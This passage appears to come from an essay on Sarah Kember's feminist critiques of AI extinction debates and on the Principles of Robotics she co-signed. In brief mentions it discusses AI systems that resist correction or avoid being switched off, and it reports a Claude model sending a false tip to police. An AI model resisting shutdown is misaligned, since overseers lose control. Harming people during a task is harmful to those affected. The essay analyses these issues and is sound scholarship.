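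The "snapped shut circle" fits a sales forecast better than an extinction forecast. Microsoft would be pleased if the kitchen it predicted became real, whereas Hubinger presumably hopes to be wrong. Yet a version of the circle operates among AI companies. Anthropic has justified building powerful AI partly by arguing that it is coming regardless, so it is better to have careful developers at the front. Each company that reasons this way makes the premise more likely to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to such development, and *Furious* shares their complaint about inevitability.

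Some people in Kember's field suspect a commercial motive behind warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Open Humanities Press' newsletter *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (2026) asks whether the warnings are hype, given that Anthropic and OpenAI were moving towards stock market listings. The press published a book on Mars that Kember edited, but the newsletter should not be taken as her view. The suspicion is reasonable, since warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful.

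It doesn't explain the evidence very well, though, because the people raising these concerns were hardly trying to promote Anthropic or raise its share price. Hubinger spoke out after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned over the danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed in November. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led a public statement on the company's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories.

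### Who is included in "we"

If AI killed everyone, rich and poor would die alike, and in that narrow sense the objection that Bassett and colleagues make to "we" would not apply. It would still apply to any disaster short of extinction. Suppose that AI brought down food and power supplies and nine in ten people died. The survivors would almost certainly not be a random tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who wrote only that "we" faced a catastrophe would have left out who was most likely to die.

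It also applies to the definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Deciding whether humanity has lost its prospects requires somebody to say what they were. A person who hopes for colonies around other stars will count some outcomes as losses that a subsistence farmer may not.

Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with "our" lives, according to TMTPost. On the question of who accepts the risk, the feminist objection strengthens the case against the companies. A small number of people are taking a risk on behalf of about eight billion others, most of whom have no say in the decision and will get a smaller share of the profits if it goes well. One can make this complaint without settling whether the risk is 10% or 1%.

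Kember and alignment researchers would probably disagree about the remedy. In *Householding*, Kember cites the economist Julie Nelson, who says that technocrats accept the ideal of human mastery over nature and see only "insufficient mastery" when something goes wrong. Much alignment research looks like an example of this thinking, since it responds to a dangerous technology with better technical control. Kember prefers "householding", a form of care directed at mutual flourishing rather than growth.

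Care seems unlikely to restrain a superintelligent system once it exists. Kember's argument works better as a reason not to build one. She says the five largest academic publishers will not shrink by themselves and need regulation, and one could say the same of AI companies. Regulating them would still take a good deal of control, but over the companies instead of the machines.

### Competition for attention

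Caroline Bassett, Kember's co-author, comes closest to criticizing the extinction debate directly in the Academia Europaea interview *Gender, technology, and resistance* (2025). She says "fake universalism" persists even when people switch from calling technology good to calling it evil, because they still assume it affects everyone equally. She also objects to developing technologies to protect "future people" while overlooking present discrimination. This objection is fair against arguments about distant descendants, but Hubinger's estimate is about the next ten years, so most of the people it concerns are already alive.

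Experiments can partly test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

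This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that people have a fixed amount of concern. But reading a headline takes little effort, while a legislature has limited time and a research funder has limited money. Either could neglect discrimination even if all its members still disapproved of it. A better test would follow grants, bills and newspaper space over several years. Autumn 2026 would be a natural starting point, since *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement.

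The two concerns may also lead to the same policies. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts responded to the resignation by calling for tighter oversight instead of panic, based on incidents already on record. Rules requiring companies to log and disclose what their models do would help people investigating discrimination and people looking for early signs of lost control.

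### The ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, who had audited face classifiers with Buolamwini, and the philosopher Émile Torres raise a more fundamental objection in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their supporters variously hope to improve human beings through technology, settle space, or do as much good as possible, including for people in the far future.

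Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements' ideals still rank some kinds of people above others. They say that people who promise utopia from AGI and people who warn of extinction share these ideals, and that both groups treat AGI as the most important thing in the world while the companies building it exploit workers and concentrate power.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered earlier versions of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They hold that it resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores a long left-wing tradition of optimism about technology. Ozy Brennan objects in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree sharply, including about whether anyone should build AGI at all.

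The critics are right that the ancestry of these ideas cannot establish whether the risk is real. A system that would resist correction would do so whatever its designers' predecessors believed about heredity. The history matters more for deciding what counts as a good future, because people with a narrow picture of the ideal human being are poor judges of everyone else's prospects. Kember's chapters on eugenics and evolutionary psychology in *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* are useful for the same question.

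Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device under the conditions in which people will use it. A system meant to do everything has no defined set of conditions, so nobody can test it adequately. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for specific purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject most of *The TESCREAL bundle*, but they too conclude that companies should not build superintelligent systems they cannot show to be safe.

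### Harms that add up

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a possible way to connect the two sides. She calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, "decisive" risk. Under "accumulative" risk, smaller harms gradually weaken the institutions that people depend on, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse. Her example combines manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust and rights. None of these would cause collapse alone, but together they leave a society unable to respond when attackers strike its power grids.

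Under this account, someone who audits a police face-recognition system may also be working on existential risk. The account also partly answers the objection to "we", because the harms fall on particular people long before they threaten everyone. An observer who looks only at averages, or only at the final catastrophe, will miss the early stages.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account describes a mechanism and a scenario, but not how probable they are, and collapse is not the same as extinction. Some harms also don't accumulate. For example, the error gaps that Buolamwini and Gebru measured shrank once people noticed them. To support the account, researchers would need to find harms that worsen one another faster than institutions can repair them. Surveillance that discourages people from exposing its faults is a plausible example. Janet's baking probably isn't, but Kember's objection to it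 doesn't depend on a connection to extinction.

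## Where AI ethics, alignment and governance cite Kember

Kember's name appears in the literature on AI alignment because she helped write the Principles of Robotics, not because of her books. The Principles have probably reached more engineers than anything she wrote alone.

### Rules for roboticists

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, brought about 25 people to a hotel in the New Forest to discuss robots. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (2010), describes a core of robotics and AI researchers, joined by academics from law, psychology, philosophy, culture and performance. Fourteen people, Kember among them, put their names to the resulting document and posted it online in 2011. A formal version, *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), came out in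 the journal *Connection Science* in 2017 with its wording almost unchanged. The five rules, in short, are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
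4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use an illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The rules are a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues object that a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm. They also think Asimov addressed his laws to the wrong party, so they place every duty on the people who design, sell, own or use robots. If the rules also covered software, Anthropic could not blame Claude Haiku 4.5 for the false tip the model sent to the Philadelphia police.

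In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), the lawyer Lilian Edwards asked whether a manufacturer is negligent if it could not "reasonably foresee" what its robot would do after months of learning. One answer, in the commentary on rule 5, is that a designer and a user can share the liability. Another suggestion there is a public register of robots, like the one for cars, so that an injured person at least knows where to start.

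After the rules, the document lists seven messages to people who work in robotics. The first is that robots could do society immense good, and the note beside it reads "fear-mongering has already happened". Joanna Bryson explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that they wanted to draw the media's attention away from certain people who were promoting fear. The seventh message therefore commits the group to contacting journalists who publish erroneous stories.

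Quoting the remark about fear-mongering as Kember's view of AI risk would be a mistake. The same sentence includes the concession that there are "legitimate concerns" about robots. That week Edwards listed fears of Skynet, the Terminator and Frankenstein, but not the argument that a capable system might resist correction. The remark's authorship is also a problem.

### Fourteen signatures

Edwards drafted the first three rules on the back of an envelope, and credits Winfield with the idea that laws should bind roboticists instead of robots. A small group that included Winfield and Bryson then added the rules on transparency and legal responsibility. Edwards's third rule had allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". The group removed this clause because it did not want anyone to arm a robot to defend itself.

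The exception for national security was another compromise. According to Bryson, most of those present had pacifist leanings. But armies already used robots, and the group decided that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. Bryson had talked to other authors and knew of none "entirely enamoured with the final product".

Edwards does not mention Kember by name. The fifth message, that roboticists should work with people from the social sciences, law, philosophy and the arts, is close to Kember's interests. It warns them to expect "assumptions, myths and narratives" from the public, and Kember had by then spent more than a decade studying such narratives. But several others at the retreat could have proposed it just as easily, and a text signed by fourteen people shows very little about what any one of them believed.

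This matters most for gender, which the Principles never mention. Edwards raised the subject in a post that week, worrying that sex robots might make people more accepting of objectification and sexual violence. Kember may have raised it too and lost the argument, or she may have thought five short rules were the wrong place for it. The published accounts don't settle the matter.

Winfield supplied the missing argument six years later, in Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2016). Starting from rule 4, he argues that a robot cannot have a gender in any meaningful sense, so a designer who gives it one can only be trying to deceive people. When the group drafted the rule, it took vulnerable users to mean children, elderly people and disabled people. Winfield now thinks that everyone is vulnerable to gender cues, and that a robot with a female body shape will provoke a gendered response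 even if it is obviously a machine. He also fears that sexualised robots will deepen the objectification of real women and girls.

I'd put the second half of this argument well ahead of the first.

 

The participants in Nass, Moon and Green's experiment responded to the gender of a computer's voice although nobody had deceived them. So Winfield is probably right that making it obvious that a robot is a machine is not enough, but for the same reason "deception" is the wrong name for the problem. A rule against gendered robots would need to be justified by the harm they do, and the evidence for that is weaker.

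### An outdated human

The robotics scholar Michael Szollosy criticises the document on different grounds in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017). He asks in his subtitle whether it is "defending an obsolete human(ism)", and argues that the participants began without an adequate understanding of what being human means. Humanism here means seeing a person as a self-contained individual, separate from tools, who decides how to use them. Rule 2 relies on this view when it divides the world into responsible humans and robots that are merely used.

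Kember had doubts about it herself. She borrowed Barad's idea of intra-action, which implies that a person and a machine are not fully separate to begin with. She was equally suspicious of artificial life researchers who advertised their programs as autonomous. Kember might therefore largely accept Szollosy's grounds for criticising a text she signed.

The rules can still work even if much of this is right. A register of cars works without a theory of the driver, and a court can hold a manufacturer liable while philosophers disagree about where the person ends and the machine begins. Bryson also defends the sharp line between people and robots on political grounds, arguing that people are so eager to identify with robots that companies and governments could blame robots for their own actions.

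Kember's later work offers some support for this. In *iMedia*, she objects to people who celebrate smart objects "in themselves" and overlook the writing and other mediation involved. Asking who is responsible for a robot is close to asking who writes a forecast. The similarity suggests that she could have endorsed rule 5, though it doesn't show that she helped write it.

### From a hotel to a standard

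Szollosy also says that the Principles failed to endure, but the record is mixed. According to Boden and colleagues, the British Standards Institution incorporated them in BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson notes that the standard lists deception and anthropomorphism, the concerns behind rule 4, as hazards.

Early alignment research also cited the Principles. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out an agenda that first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Under "professional ethics" they ask what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI, and list the Principles among several earlier projects on the question. Their citation, reference 26, gives the first ten authors in alphabetical order followed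 by "et al.", so it names Kember but not Winfield, who did much more of the documented drafting.

That citation is to a committee's work. Russell and colleagues do not discuss Kember's feminist writing, and they mention gender only when they say that inequality caused by automation may fall along lines of race, class and gender.

Their agenda also fits a little awkwardly with the document they cite. Boden and colleagues mention off-switches as something a designer can simply provide, whereas Russell and colleagues treat designing systems that will not try to avoid being switched off as an open research problem. The positions are compatible, because a company can be fully responsible for a machine that it cannot stop. But a liability rule only gives the company a motive to build a working switch, and the company still has to work out how.

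The later influence of the British rules is harder to trace. In a 2023 note, Bryson argued that the AI principles adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and taken up by the G20 in 2019 are essentially the five British rules in a slightly different order, with human wellbeing replacing the rule on weapons. This seems to overstate the similarity, since the OECD text includes a call for AI that reduces gender and other inequalities, which the British rules lack. Two committees could also easily arrive at safety, transparency and accountability independently.

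*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanlike robots, retains "the view of robots as tools". This matches the Principles, but the view is far too common to count as evidence of borrowing. *Humanoid Factors* goes beyond the Principles when it adds that workplaces may ban degrading behaviour towards robots because such behaviour damages trust and social norms among people.

### Who cites the books

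Kember's *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* (2003) drew on Lucy Suchman's idea of situated action. Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) lists that book and Kember's *Virtual Anxiety* in its bibliography.

Suchman cites the second of these in a handbook chapter from the following year. The German translation, *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen* (Suchman, 2019), lists Kember's book with histories by Paul Edwards, Alison Adam and Katherine Hayles. Suchman credits the four with examining how the sciences of information and cognition displaced bodies and experience. In a footnote, Suchman recommends Kember again on artificial life, which the chapter leaves out for lack of space. For feminist theory and intelligent machines, Suchman recommends Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998), calling it the most comprehensive work on the subject.

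More recent authors sometimes don't cite Kember where one might expect it. *Queer Reflections on AI* (2024), edited by Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss, collects essays on AI, gender and sexuality. Ute Kalender's chapter criticises cyberfeminists old and new for using disability as a source of striking images while neglecting disabled people's knowledge. Os Keyes's conclusion urges queer theorists to build things as well as interpret them, and takes Philip Agre as a model, as Kember had done two decades earlier. Neither chapter's bibliography includes Kember, although Keyes's lists Adam.

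This sample is small, and two chapters are not enough to show whether the rest of a collection cites Kember. Several obvious candidates remain unchecked: *The Smart Wife*, UNESCO's 2019 report, the collection *Feminist AI* (2023), the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) and the latest International AI Safety Report. Even if none of these five cited Kember, other work in AI ethics or alignment might, since the two fields together produce thousands of papers a year.

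### Reasons for leaving her out

One possible reason is that AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and mapped who had written with whom.

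In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. When they kept the network the same and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups are further apart than would be expected by chance.

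The gap is smaller than the abstract implies, though. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a few authors connect the two sides, and that the best-connected 1% lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But shuffling the labels only lowered that figure to 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few authors comes from the way co-authorship works in general. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both sides, which would be unlikely if the two sides were completely separate.

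The study also counts co-authors rather than citations, and people can cite someone they would never write with. Its 58 references include *Gender Shades* and the book *Data Feminism*, but nothing by Kember. The split might help explain why an alignment researcher doesn't know her work, but it can't explain why Kalender and Keyes leave her out, since they share most of her interests.

Differences in discipline and vocabulary probably matter more on the technical side. Kember writes books and essays for people who study media, while machine-learning researchers mostly read conference papers. A researcher from that field who opened *iMedia* would find the terms "scientism" and "physics envy" but no datasets or error rates. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' common complaint that calls for justice are hard to turn into code, and Kember's "connecting algorithm" would do little to change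 those engineers' minds.

Her work is also old by the field's standards. *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* came out before deep learning became dominant, and her articles on faces also describe older methods. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because Adam's book is five years older and Keyes still lists it.

The best explanation for how rarely the humanities cite Kember may be her subject. Adam wrote about AI, while Kember wrote about artificial life, a neighbouring field that attracts far less attention today. An author who needs one feminist book on thinking machines will choose the one with that subject in its title. Counting citations of both books in AI ethics papers since 2020 would test this explanation. The books have similar methods and vocabulary, so if Adam's were cited far more often, that would suggest Kember lost more readers through her choice of subject than through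 her way of writing.
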